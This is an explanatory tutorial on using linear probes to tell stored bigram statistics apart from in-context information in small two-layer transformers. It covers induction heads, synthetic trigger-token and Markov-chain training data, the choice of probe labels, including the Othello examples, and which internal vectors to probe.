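# Probing small transformers for stored bigrams and context information

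## Small transformers, two sources of prediction, and what a linear probe is

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its predictions can use two sources of information. The first is regularities stored in the model's weights during training, such as how often one token follows another in the training text. The second is regularities in the sequence it is reading, which may contradict the stored ones. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) gives the example of a text that ends "John gave a book to". The word "to" alone makes "the" a good guess, but if Mary appears earlier in the text, "Mary" may be a better guess.

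Probing tests which information a model carries and where. A researcher records the vectors that the model computes on many sequences, then trains a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the sequence from one of those vectors. If the probe does well on new sequences, the vector contains information about that property. But the probe's success may not be due to the model's training, because the input tokens already carry a good deal of information before any trained weight acts on them, and the probe itself learns from its labels. These explanations are easiest to tell apart in a model small enough to write down in full.

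### The forward pass

The model here has two layers, each with one attention head and one feed-forward layer. The equations follow those of Chen and colleagues and also leave out layer normalization, a rescaling step that larger models need for stable training.

Call the tokens of the sequence $z_1, \dots, z_T$. Each token has a vector $w_E(z_t)$ with $d$ entries, each position has a vector $p_t$ of the same length, and their sum is the embedding:

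$$x_t = w_E(z_t) + p_t .$$

Attention then brings in material from other positions. For every position $s$ up to and including $t$, the head computes a score $x_t^\top W^1_{QK}\, x_s$. The softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns these scores into positive weights $A^1_{t,s}$ that sum to one. The attention output is the weighted sum

$$h^1_t = \sum_{s \le t} A^1_{t,s}\, W^1_V\, x_s .$$

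$W^1_{QK}$ determines which positions the head takes information from, and $W^1_V$ determines what information it takes and the form in which that information arrives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on this separation.

The feed-forward layer $F_1$, usually two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, works on one position at a time. Its output is $f^1_t = F_1(x_t + h^1_t)$, and layer 1 ends by adding everything up:

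$$x^1_t = x_t + h^1_t + f^1_t .$$

Layer 2 applies the same steps to $x^1_t$ with its own weights, producing $x^2_t$. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then turns $x^2_t$ into one score per vocabulary token, $\xi_t = W_U x^2_t$, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

| Vector | Name | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| $x_t$ | embedding | token vector plus position vector |
| $h^1_t$, $h^2_t$ | attention outputs | weighted sums over positions up to $t$ |
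| $f^1_t$, $f^2_t$ | feed-forward outputs | computed from the sum at position $t$ only |
| $x^1_t$, $x^2_t$ | residual stream after layers 1 and 2 | running sum of everything above it |
| $\xi_t$ | scores (logits) | unembedding of $x^2_t$ |

The residual stream is a plain sum, and the unembedding is linear, so the scores split into one part per component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this out for transformers of any depth. For two layers it reads

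$$\xi_t = W_U x_t + W_U h^1_t + W_U f^1_t + W_U h^2_t + W_U f^2_t .$$

Each term in this sum measures only a direct contribution. The vector $h^1_t$ also changes what layer 2 computes, and that effect is included in $h^2_t$ and $f^2_t$. A feed-forward layer works on a single position, but its output can also carry information about earlier tokens, because attention may already have moved that information into the position's residual stream.

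### Stored bigrams and context information

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. A bigram table lists, for each current token, the probability of each possible next token. Stored bigrams are probabilities of this kind that the model has learned in training and holds in its weights. They depend only on the current token, so they don't change between sequences. Context information is anything about the earlier tokens in the sequence that can't be determined from the current token alone.

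Removing both layers, as Elhage and colleagues do, shows how weights can store a bigram table. The embedding then feeds directly into the unembedding and, without position vectors, the scores after token $i$ are $W_U w_E(i)$. The model can't use information from any other position, so the best it can do is match the logarithms of the bigram probabilities. Deeper models keep this direct path as the term $W_U x_t$, which seems to help with pairs like "Barack" and "Obama". Feed-forward layers can store bigrams too, because they also receive the current token. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) shows how a single feed-forward matrix could hold the whole table.

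The running example has a vocabulary of four tokens, a, b, c and d. The sequence is "a b c d a", and the model must predict what follows the last a.

| Next token | Stored probability after a | Times it followed a in this sequence |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0 |
| b | 0.1 | 1 |
| c | 0.6 | 0 |
| d | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the stored bigram, c is the most likely token after a, but in this sequence b always follows a, so the right answer is b. The two columns can disagree because of how the training data is generated. In the data of Bietti and colleagues, most tokens follow one shared bigram table, but each sequence also has a few trigger tokens, whose successor is drawn anew for each sequence and stays fixed within it. Here a is a trigger. In many other training sequences it is an ordinary token, and the 0.6 for c comes from those sequences.

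A little arithmetic shows how the sources meet in the scores. Suppose the weights contribute exactly the logarithms of the stored probabilities, and an attention output adds an amount $s$ to the score of b. The probability of b becomes

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{s}}{0.9 + 0.1\,e^{s}} .$$

Token b overtakes c once $e^s$ passes 6, at $s \approx 1.8$, and reaches 95 percent probability at $s \approx 5.1$. When $s$ is below 1.8, the context information has already changed the scores, but the model's top answer is still c. The top answer is therefore a poor guide to what the vectors contain, which is one reason to use a probe.

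How much a single sighting of "a b" should count depends on the training data. With triggers, one sighting is enough to determine what follows "a". *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) studies sequences that each follow their own random rule, with no shared table. If every rule is equally likely beforehand, the best prediction after one sighting is $(1+1)/(4+1) = 0.4$ for b and 0.2 for each other token. A model that gave b 95 percent on such data would be overconfident.

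A prediction can also require both stored probabilities and context information. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. When the set was small, the trained network used the sequence to identify which chain it came from, then predicted the next state using that chain's transition table, which was stored in the weights.

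### How two attention heads produce b

Predicting b by copying takes two attention heads, one in each layer. Elhage and colleagues named the one in the second layer the induction head. We number the positions in "a b c d a" from 1 to 5.

In layer 1, a previous-token head puts nearly all its attention weight on the position just before the current one. At position 2, which holds b, it copies in the identity of the previous token, a. The matrix $W^1_V$ maps this copy to different directions of the residual stream from those that hold b, so the stream at position 2 stores the two tokens separately. The head does the same at every later position.

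In layer 2, the induction head acts at position 5, where the current token is a. Its matrix $W^2_{QK}$ gives a high attention score to positions whose copied predecessor equals the current token, and position 2 is the only match. The head reads the token stored there, b, and writes a vector that raises the score of b. A head that matched equal tokens directly would attend to the a at position 1 instead of the b that follows it. The copy made in layer 1 avoids this by shifting the match forward one position.

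This mechanism doesn't use the probability of b after a in the training data. Elhage and colleagues tested this with sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which token usually follows another are useless. The induction heads still attended to earlier copies of the token that came next.

The mechanism uses two layers because in layer 1 the vector at position 2 contains only the identity of b and its position, and nothing marks it as the token after an a. Bietti and colleagues measured how accurately trained models predict the token after a trigger, from the trigger's second occurrence on. A two-layer model reached over 99 percent accuracy when the set of triggers was the same in all sequences and 95 percent when each sequence had random ones, while a single-layer model reached around 55 percent. The mechanism does not need feed-forward layers, since *The Evolution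 of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) gives a construction with attention alone, one head per layer, that computes the bigram frequencies of the present sequence.

Trained heads are looser than this outline. In the account that D'Angelo and colleagues give, every earlier position contributes something, and a match multiplies its weight by a factor $e^{\beta}$. The example has four pairs of a predecessor and its successor: "a b", "b c", "c d" and "d a". Only "a b" matches, so b receives

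$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + 3},$$

which is 0.25 at $\beta = 0$, about 0.87 at $\beta = 3$, and close to 1 only when $\beta$ is large. The softness has a use when the model must match several tokens at once and exact matches are rare, since partial matches then still count for something. The route through the network can vary as well. In the networks that Gibson and colleagues took apart, the information for the match ran mainly through the first feed-forward layer, which the textbook mechanism does not need. A researcher who looked for it only in the attention output could miss part of it.

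### Linear probes

Let $h$ be any one of the vectors named above, recorded at a chosen position while the model's weights stay frozen. A linear probe predicts a label $y$ from it by

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_{\text{probe}}\, h + b_{\text{probe}}) .$$

The label might be the previous token, or the token that followed the last occurrence of the current one. Fitting adjusts only $W_{\text{probe}}$ and $b_{\text{probe}}$ to minimize the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. Bietti and colleagues used vectors of 128 entries in their model and a vocabulary of 65 tokens. A probe for those vectors, with one label per token, has 8,385 adjustable parameters. The fitting problem is convex, so an optimizer can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

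*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method under this name for image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. According to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), others had fitted classifiers to word embeddings the year before.

A more flexible classifier could extract more information than a linear probe, but a linear probe is a better test of whether the information is in a usable form. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes hold at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. The argument for linear probes is somewhat stronger in a transformer, because every component takes its input from the residual stream through a matrix.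 As Ferrando and colleagues point out, the unembedding has the same form as a probe whose labels are the vocabulary. Information that a linear probe can recover is therefore at least in a form that the next component could use.

"Linearly decodable" has an exact meaning. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, count a label $y$ as linearly represented when some $W$ and $b$ exist for which

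$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $\ell$ is a loss, such as the error rate, $\varepsilon$ is the loss that the researcher will tolerate, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of input sequences. The claim holds for one model, one vector, one label and one distribution, and a change in any of these can reverse it. Their best illustration is a transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece scored only 62 to 75 percent. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99 percent. The network was the same, and so was the board.

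So a failed linear probe does not show that the information is missing. Suppose a vector stores the current token and the previous token from the four-token vocabulary in separate directions, and the label is whether the two are equal. Any linear score is a number for the current token plus a number for the previous one. The scores for "a a" and "b b" then have the same total as the scores for "a b" and "b a", so no threshold can have both equal pairs above it and both unequal pairs below. Every linear probe on this vector must make mistakes, even though the vector determines the answer. A probe with a nonlinear hidden layer could get it right.

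A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions "leftover" information that later computation never uses, and the running example contains some. The previous-token head copies in the preceding token at every position, so at position 5 it copies in d. A probe on the residual stream there could recover d without error, but the induction head needs only the current token at position 5, and d plays no part in predicting b. Lee and colleagues accordingly treat the formation of a representation and its use as separate claims. A probe can provide evidence that a representation has formed, but evidence that the model uses it requires an intervention, in which researchers deliberately change the vector and observe the output.

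A probe's success also doesn't show that training put the information there. Embeddings with random values already distinguish the token a from the other three. A probe trained on such embeddings, with the stored probabilities as labels, can itself learn to output 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 for the token a. The model would have contributed only a way to recognize that token. This is the main reason a probe's accuracy means little without a baseline.

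### Why small models

In ordinary text, nobody knows the true probability that "Mary" comes next, so nobody can say exactly what a perfect model would have stored or inferred. With artificial data, the researcher writes the bigram table and draws the triggers, and so knows the right label for every position in every sequence. Gibson and colleagues could also compute four ideal predictors exactly, and they measured how close the trained network came to each. The predictors differ in whether they rely on memorized chains or only on the present sequence, and in whether they count single states or adjacent pairs.

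Small models are also practical because a researcher can compare a probe's results with the weights themselves. The full bigram table has 16 entries for the four-token vocabulary and 4,225 for the 65 characters used by Bietti and colleagues, who also froze several matrices at their random starting values so that each remaining matrix had an identifiable function. Elhage and colleagues note that a token-by-token matrix of this kind has about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If a probing method gives wrong results on a small model, there is little reason to trust it on a model where this comparison is impossible.

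There is only partial evidence that findings from small transformers carry over to large models. Elhage and colleagues report that large models also form many induction heads, built on previous-token heads in the same way. But the models they analyzed in detail had no feed-forward layers, which make up about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They had made much less progress in understanding those layers.

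## Choosing training data and probe labels

The training data must contain sequences where the stored probabilities and the context predict different tokens. If the sequence in the running example had been "a c b d a", the label at the last position would be c for either prediction, because c followed a earlier in the sequence and is also the most likely token after a under the stored probabilities. A probe learns only from the recorded vectors and the labels. If the two labels agreed in every sequence, fitting a probe for the stored prediction would be the same problem as fitting one for the prediction from context, and would produce the same probe.

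### Why ordinary text is a poor start

In ordinary text the sources agree much of the time. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, give the example of computer science books, where "Turing" commonly follows "Alan" but another surname, such as "Baker", sometimes does. In their simplified model of such text, a fraction $f_r$ of tokens are rare and have no usual partner. Every other token has one usual partner, and a fraction $f_v$ of the time the present sequence pairs it with something else. The stored association and the context then give the same answer on a fraction

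$$(1 - f_r)(1 - f_v)$$

of predictions. With $f_r = 0.1$ and $f_v = 0.2$, that is 72 percent. A probe could score 72 percent on the context labels by learning the usual partner of each common token, with no context information at all.

The overlap also affects what the model learns. For two-layer transformers without feed-forward layers, Musat and colleagues prove under simplifying assumptions that the average training signal for the copying mechanism shrinks once the stored associations are in place. It falls to about $f_r + (1 - f_r) f_v$ of its previous size, or 28 percent with the numbers above. The mechanism therefore forms later, and a probe on an early checkpoint may find no context information because the model hasn't yet learned to collect any. Repetition strengthens the signal roughly in proportion to $b$, the number of times the relevant pair appears in a long context.

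### Trigger tokens with a new successor in each sequence

In the trigger data of Bietti and colleagues, stored bigrams and context information give different predictions at known positions. They start from tiny Shakespeare, a small text file with 65 distinct characters, and count the characters and the pairs of adjacent characters. The character counts give the single-token frequencies $\pi_u$, and the pair counts give the shared bigram table $\pi_b(j \mid i)$, the probability of $j$ after $i$. They then generate each sequence as follows.

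1. Choose $K$ trigger tokens. These are either the same in every sequence (usually the $K$ most frequent characters) or a new draw from $\pi_u$ without repeats.
2. For each trigger, draw an output token, in most experiments uniformly from the whole vocabulary. Two triggers may share an output.
3. Draw the first token of the sequence from $\pi_u$.
4. Draw every later token from $\pi_b$, given the token before it. If the token before it is a trigger, write that trigger's output instead.

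Each sequence has 256 tokens, and every training step uses 512 new sequences. In the running example, a is a trigger and b is its output. The sequence contains no evidence that b follows the a at position 1, but by position 5 the earlier "a b" is enough to predict b. Context labels should therefore come only from the second occurrence of a trigger onward.

Random triggers are better than fixed ones for separating stored bigrams from context information. If a is a trigger in every sequence, the model never sees it as an ordinary token. The table's 0.6 for c after a then plays no part in training, so a probe for it tests for something the model could not have learned. Bietti and colleagues found that with fixed triggers, the second-layer head responded only to the tokens that had served as triggers, which suggests that the attention weights had stored the list of triggers. With random triggers,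 the head responded to every repeated token. The model then often predicted the copied token instead of following the stored bigram, unless the copied token was also among the top stored predictions, in which case it tended to follow the stored ones.

They do alter the stored table slightly. Suppose token $i$ acts as a trigger at a share $\rho_i$ of its occurrences, and $\pi_o$ is the distribution of outputs. The best prediction from $i$ alone is then roughly

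$$(1 - \rho_i)\,\pi_b(j \mid i) + \rho_i\,\pi_o(j \mid i).$$

With $\rho_i = 0.2$ and uniform outputs over four tokens, an entry of 0.6 in the original table becomes $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.53$. A researcher who compared the model with the original table would mistake the difference for an error. Counting pairs in the generated sequences gives the right target. (The running example keeps 0.6 for simplicity.)

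Drawing the outputs from the bigram table would more or less remove this correction but make disagreements rarer. In the example, the output of a would be c, the stored favorite, in 60 percent of sequences instead of 25 percent. Bietti and colleagues trained models on both kinds of output. Models trained on bigram outputs lost accuracy on outputs from a different distribution, while models trained on uniform outputs did well on both distributions.

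Models learned the copying mechanism more slowly when triggers were random, few in number, or fixed but all rare, so it makes sense to check accuracy on later trigger occurrences before probing. If a trigger draws itself as its output, the rest of the sequence is that one token repeated, so it is worth excluding this case when generating data. Chen and colleagues use a noisy version of the task, which matters for deciding which source a prediction came from.

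### Sequences from a finite set of Markov chains

Trigger data has one shared table with a few exceptions per sequence. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced a recipe with no shared table, and Gibson and colleagues later used nearly the same one.

1. Fix the number of states, $C = 10$, and the number of chains, $K$.
2. For each chain, fill in a transition table. For every current state, draw the ten next-state probabilities from a flat Dirichlet distribution, under which all possible sets of probabilities are equally likely.
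3. Keep the same $K$ tables throughout training.
4. For each sequence, pick one of the tables at random. Draw the first state from that chain's long-run frequencies, then follow the table, typically for 256 states.
5. For testing, draw new tables in the same way and generate sequences from those as well.

The average of many random tables is nearly uniform, so when $K$ is large, the current state alone barely helps predict the next one. A probe with labels based on a single stored bigram table would therefore have little to detect. The model can instead store the $K$ tables separately, but they help only once it can tell from the sequence which one applies.

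The four ideal predictors that Gibson and colleagues compared with their network have simple formulas. Write $\mu$ for the current state, $\tau$ for a candidate next state and $n$ for the number of states so far. The two generalizing predictors count within the sequence:

$$\text{1-Gen: } \frac{n_\tau + 1}{n + C}, \qquad \text{2-Gen: } \frac{m_{\tau\mu} + 1}{n_\mu + C}.$$

Here $n_\tau$ is the number of times $\tau$ has occurred, $m_{\tau\mu}$ the number of moves from $\mu$ to $\tau$, and $n_\mu$ the number of moves out of $\mu$. The two memorizing predictors average the stored tables:

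$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, T^{(k)}_{\tau\mu}.$$

The probability of moving from $\mu$ to $\tau$ in chain $k$ is $T^{(k)}_{\tau\mu}$, and the weight $w_k$ is the probability that chain $k$ produced the sequence. The predictor 1-Mem computes the weights from single states, with $w_k$ proportional to $\prod_i p_k(s_i)$, where $p_k(s)$ is the long-run frequency of state $s$ in chain $k$. The predictor 2-Mem uses the transitions, with $w_k$ proportional to $p_k(s_1) \prod_{i \ge 2} T^{(k)}_{s_i s_{i-1}}$. Park and colleagues call the memorizing predictors "retrieval" and the generalizing ones "inference".

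Two chains on the four-token vocabulary show how they differ. Both move around a circle of the tokens a, b, c and d, in that order. From any token, chain 1 stays put with probability 0.1, moves one place on with 0.1, two places with 0.6 and three places with 0.2. After a, these are the stored probabilities of the running example. Chain 2 is the same except that it moves one place with probability 0.6 and two places with 0.1. The sequence "a b c d a" consists of four moves of one place, so chain 2 makes it $6^4 = 1{,}296$ times as likely as chain 1 does. But both chains visit all four tokens equally often in the long run, so 1-Mem can't distinguish them.

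| Predictor | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2-Gen | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1-Mem | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 2-Mem | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Both predictors based on pairs favor b here, and more data from chain 2 would bring their predictions closer together. On a chain outside the training set, their predictions stay different however long the sequence runs. For example, a new chain might always move three places on, producing "a d c b a d" and so forth. Chains 1 and 2 both give such a move probability 0.2, so the sequence never makes one of them more likely than the other. 2-Mem therefore always gives d a probability of 0.2 after a, while 2-Gen gives it $21/24$, or 0.875, after 20 moves from a to d.

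Trained networks show the same split. When Park and colleagues trained models on few chains, the models predicted well on those chains and badly on new ones, but this gap almost disappeared with more than about 64 chains. Gibson and colleagues put the boundary near 94 chains in their network. Somewhat above the boundary, a network first learned to count pairs and then, with much more training, switched to memorized tables. The right label can therefore depend on the checkpoint as well as on the data. Park and colleagues also found that a weighted average of the four predictors matched the model's outputs almost perfectly, so a network between two regimes may be combining predictors.

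Sequence length matters too. With 128 chains, Gibson and colleagues calculate that 2-Mem comes close to its best performance after roughly 100 states, while 2-Gen needs about 10,000 to match it. At 256 states the two still differ, even on training chains. But with few chains and long sequences, 1-Mem and 2-Mem both identify the right chain and make the same predictions, so tests on the training chains can't distinguish them.

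### What each label measures

Six labels cover most questions a researcher would want to ask about these models. The table gives the labels' values at the last position of "a b c d a", using chains 1 and 2 for the final row.

| Label | Value | Source it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | a | Neither; the embedding supplies it |
| Previous token | d | Context, apart from what the current token predicts |
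| Stored next-token distribution | 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 | Stored bigrams, but the current token determines it |
| Sequence-specific successor | b | Context |
| In-context pair counts | "a b", "b c", "c d", "d a", once each | Context |
| Chain identity | chain 2, probability above 0.999 | Context, interpreted through stored tables |

The current token is mostly useful as a check on the code, since a probe should recover it easily from the embedding. The stored distribution is troublesome because a probe can learn it from the training labels, as happened earlier with random embeddings.

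The previous token isn't purely context information, because the current token partly predicts it. In chain 1, the token before an a is c 60 percent of the time. A probe given only the current token could therefore predict the previous one with 60 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent by chance. Only accuracy above 60 percent would be evidence of context information.

The sequence-specific successor is the most direct label for trigger data, if the researcher scores it at positions where it differs from the most likely successor in the stored bigrams. Pair counts suit models that may count pairs, as 2-Gen does. These labels are numeric, so they require a regression probe.

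For chain identity, the probabilities $w_k$ that an ideal observer would assign to the chains are a better probe label than the true chain. After the first token of a sequence, chains 1 and 2 are equally likely, so no model could name the true chain more than half the time, and a probe for it would look weak even if the model were perfect. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of transformers trained on several variants of the board game Othello, fits its game-identity probes to exact Bayesian probabilities. A good score on one label is stronger evidence when a plausible rival label scores worse on the same vector. Gibson and colleagues fitted linear decoders for both chain probabilities and pair statistics to the same vectors in a memorizing network, and the results favored the chain probabilities.

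### How the wording of a label can hide information

Othello-GPT, the board-game transformer mentioned earlier, shows how much a probe's results depend on its labels. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses in a line. The network has eight layers and learned only from lists of moves. The researchers who trained it found that nonlinear probes could recover the colors on the board but linear probes could not, and concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

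In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels from "black", "white" and "empty" to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the color of the player to move. This raised linear probe accuracy from about 75 to 99 percent, as described earlier. With the old labels, linear probes hardly improved after the first layer. A linear probe on an untrained network scored around 35 percent. A nonlinear probe scored 98.7 percent on the black-and-white labels, so the colors were recoverable even without the new labels.

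The reason is the same as for the label "current token equals previous token", which no linear probe could get right. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that belongs to the player to move and $-1$ for an opponent's disc, and let $p$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. A disc is black exactly when the product $mp$ is $+1$. If the residual stream holds $m$ and $p$ in separate directions, a linear probe can only add them, so it can't compute their product.

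The 75 percent seems to reflect almost no success on color. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 percent accuracy right after the first layer's attention. On average, slightly under half the squares are empty during a 60-move game, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of every disc would score about 73 percent.

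Later work supports the relative labels. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the probes with a predictor that uses which player placed each disc but ignores all flips. On the black-and-white labels, that predictor reached 80 percent and the linear probe 74. On the relative labels, the predictor reached 81 percent and the linear probe 99, so disc placement alone can't explain the probe's score. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the directions used by its relative-label probe and fitted a new probe to what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4 percent to 33, which is chance level and good evidence against a second linear copy of the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) also starts from labels relative to the player to move, and adds that separate probes for each square miss structure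 that the squares and colors share.

Chess models behave in the same way, according to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024). That study read the board only at points in the game record where White was to move. "Mine" always means white at those points, so the two sets of labels are the same. Restricting the positions is thus another way to make a label linear, but it doesn't show how the model represents the board on Black's turns.

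Suppose a researcher using trigger data labels every position in a sequence with the output of trigger a. An induction head retrieves the successor of the current token, so it retrieves a's output when the current token is a and would not be expected to retrieve it elsewhere. The probe could fail at most positions even though the model predicts perfectly after every repeated a. Labeling each position with the successor of the current token would match what the head retrieves.

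### Behavioral tests to run alongside a probe

A probe result is easier to interpret alongside a test of what the model predicts when only stored bigrams or only context can help. Musat and colleagues built two such tests for a small two-layer transformer. Each sequence has four pairs of tokens followed by a query token, and the model must predict the query token's partner. The vocabulary has 16 common tokens with usual partners and 64 rare tokens. The researchers kept redrawing the rare tokens' embeddings so that the model couldn't memorize anything about them.

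The test for context use has only rare tokens, and the model can answer only by finding the query's pair in the sequence. The test for stored use has only common tokens, and shuffling the context removes the correct pair, so the model has to use a stored association to answer.

These tests, which Musat and colleagues call "probes", measure the model's accuracy on specially chosen inputs, without fitting a classifier or reading any internal vector. The "memory recall probes" of Bietti and colleagues also involve no fitting, but they check a weight matrix directly. Because "probe" is used in different ways, the label "probe accuracy" on a graph's axis can be confusing, and it is worth checking which meaning applies.

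For models trained on a set of chains, Park and colleagues used two other tests. The first shuffles the sequence's tokens. Changing "a b c d a" to "a c b d a" keeps the single-token counts but changes the pairs, so 1-Gen's prediction stays the same, while the 0.4 probability that 2-Gen assigned to b moves to c. A large change in the model's output therefore suggests that it relies on pairs. The second test uses sequences from a chain outside the training set and reconstructs a transition table from the model's predictions. If that table is closer to the training tables than to an equal number of newly drawn ones, the model is probably using memorized chains.

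A low score on a behavioral test does not show that the information is missing. Musat and colleagues trained a model that scored 77 percent on the context test but only 22 percent on the stored test. They then removed everything from its weights except the component that maps each common token to its usual partner. The stored score rose to 99 percent and the context score fell to 1 percent. The associations were therefore already in the weights, and the copying mechanism, which had no correct pair to copy from on the stored test, had probably overridden them.

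## Choosing which vector to probe

A probe can recover only information that the forward pass has already put in the vector it reads. In a small model, a researcher can work out much of what a vector contains before fitting a probe. For example, a probe on the embedding will find the current token whether or not training succeeded, and a probe for b at the last position of "a b c d a" should do no better than guessing until the second attention layer has run. Probing is most informative where the architecture does not already determine the result.

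### The example, vector by vector

This trace uses hard attention: each head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score and splits it evenly in a tie. The head in layer 1 copies the previous token, and the head in layer 2 is the induction head. As in the simplified model of Bietti and colleagues, only layer 2 has a feed-forward layer, which maps the current token to the logarithms of its stored next-token probabilities. Position 1 has no previous token, so the trace sets the first head's output there to zero. (With a real softmax, the head would have to attend to position 1 itself. It would write a copy of a there, and position 1 would become a second match for the a at position 5.)

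Write $w_a$ for the token vector of a, and likewise for the other tokens. After layer 1, the residual stream at position 2 is

$$x^1_2 = w_b + p_2 + W^1_V (w_a + p_1).$$

At position 5, the induction head puts all its weight on position 2. Its matrix $W^2_V$ multiplies the whole stream at that position, including the part that the first head wrote:

$$h^2_5 = W^2_V w_b + W^2_V W^1_V w_a + W^2_V (p_2 + W^1_V p_1).$$

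The first term is the b that the model needs. The second term is the token a, which the first head copied from position 1 to position 2 and the second head copied from there to position 5. The last term holds position vectors, which the table leaves out.

| Vector | At position 2 (token b) | At position 5 (token a) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding $x_t$ | b | a |
| First attention output $h^1_t$ | copy of a | copy of d |
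| First feed-forward output $f^1_t$ | nothing (no such layer here) | nothing |
| Stream after layer 1, $x^1_t$ | b, copy of a | a, copy of d |
| Second-layer key | copy of a | copy of d |
| Second-layer query | b | a |
| Second attention output $h^2_t$ | a, b and a remapped copy of a, at half strength | b, remapped copy of a |
| Second feed-forward output $f^2_t$ | stored scores after b | stored scores after a |
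| Final stream $x^2_t$ | everything in $x^1_2$, $h^2_2$ and $f^2_2$ | a, copy of d, b, remapped copy of a, stored scores after a |

Neither position 1 nor position 2 has b as its predecessor, but the head's weights must still sum to one, so the second attention output at position 2 is the average of the two positions. A probe could find a or b in this average even though the head has retrieved nothing useful.

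Gibson and colleagues write the prediction of a two-layer model without feed-forward layers as a weighted sum of four routes from the input tokens to the output. At position 5 it reads

$$w_A\, x_5 + w_B \sum_{s} A^1_{5,s}\, x_s + w_C \sum_{s} A^2_{5,s}\, x_s + w_D \sum_{s}\sum_{r} A^2_{5,s} A^1_{s,r}\, x_r .$$

With hard attention, the four terms deliver a, d, b and a, in that order. The model needs only the third to predict b, and the fourth is the a that was copied twice. At the start of training, however, both heads spread their weight evenly over the sequence, so all three routes through attention return roughly the frequencies of the tokens so far. A probe on an attention output from an early checkpoint would mostly find those frequencies.

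### Embeddings and attention outputs

The embedding contains only the current token and its position. If a probe on the embedding predicts a context label better than chance, then the token or the position partly predicts that label. A probe on a later vector is evidence of context information only if it beats the embedding probe's score.

An attention output can contain any information from the residual streams at positions up to and including the current one, so a head that attends partly to the current position brings in the current token directly. On $h^1_5$, a probe for the previous token should find d. If the probe clearly beats a guess based on the current token, the head is probably copying the previous token. If the probe fails, this head's output does not encode the previous token linearly, but in a larger model another head's output might.

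The best vector to probe for the successor b is $h^2_5$, the first vector at position 5 that contains b. It excludes the position's own embedding, but not everything in it is context information, because it also contains a remapped copy of the current token a. The induction head attends to positions whose copied predecessor equals the current token, and it brings that copy back too. A probe can recover a from this copy and learn the bigram probabilities that go with it.

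The model itself seems to make little use of the remapped copy. Elhage and colleagues call two copying steps in a row a "virtual attention head" and found that such heads tend to matter little in small two-layer models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows the copy more explicitly, in a two-layer model without feed-forward layers that was trained to find the label of a query item in a list of item-label pairs. Only four parts of that model's residual stream could become active: the embeddings, the first head's copies, the second head's copies of embeddings, and the second head's copies of the first head's copies.

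They then built a variant that places these four parts side by side instead of adding them, so each part has its own output weight. After training, only the third part, which holds the retrieved label, had a large weight. The fourth part, which would hold the remapped a, was present in the final vector, where a probe could have read it easily, but the output layer gave it almost no weight.

### The output matrix and the sum over heads

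The matrix $W^1_V$ is usually a product of two smaller ones. A value matrix compresses each $d$-entry stream vector to the head's own dimension $d_h$, and an output matrix expands the result back to $d$ entries:

$$r_t = \sum_{s \le t} A^1_{t,s}\, W_{\text{val}}\, x_s, \qquad h^1_t = W_{\text{out}}\, r_t .$$

A researcher can probe either $r_t$ or $h^1_t$. If the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are linearly independent, expanding $r_t$ into $h^1_t$ loses no information. Any linear probe on $r_t$ then has an equivalent on $h^1_t$, but the probe on $r_t$ needs fewer parameters because the vector is shorter. A typical head discards information at the value matrix, since $d_h$ is usually between a tenth and a hundredth of $d$, according to Elhage and colleagues. A failed probe on $r_t$ can therefore mean that the head never copied the information into $r_t$.

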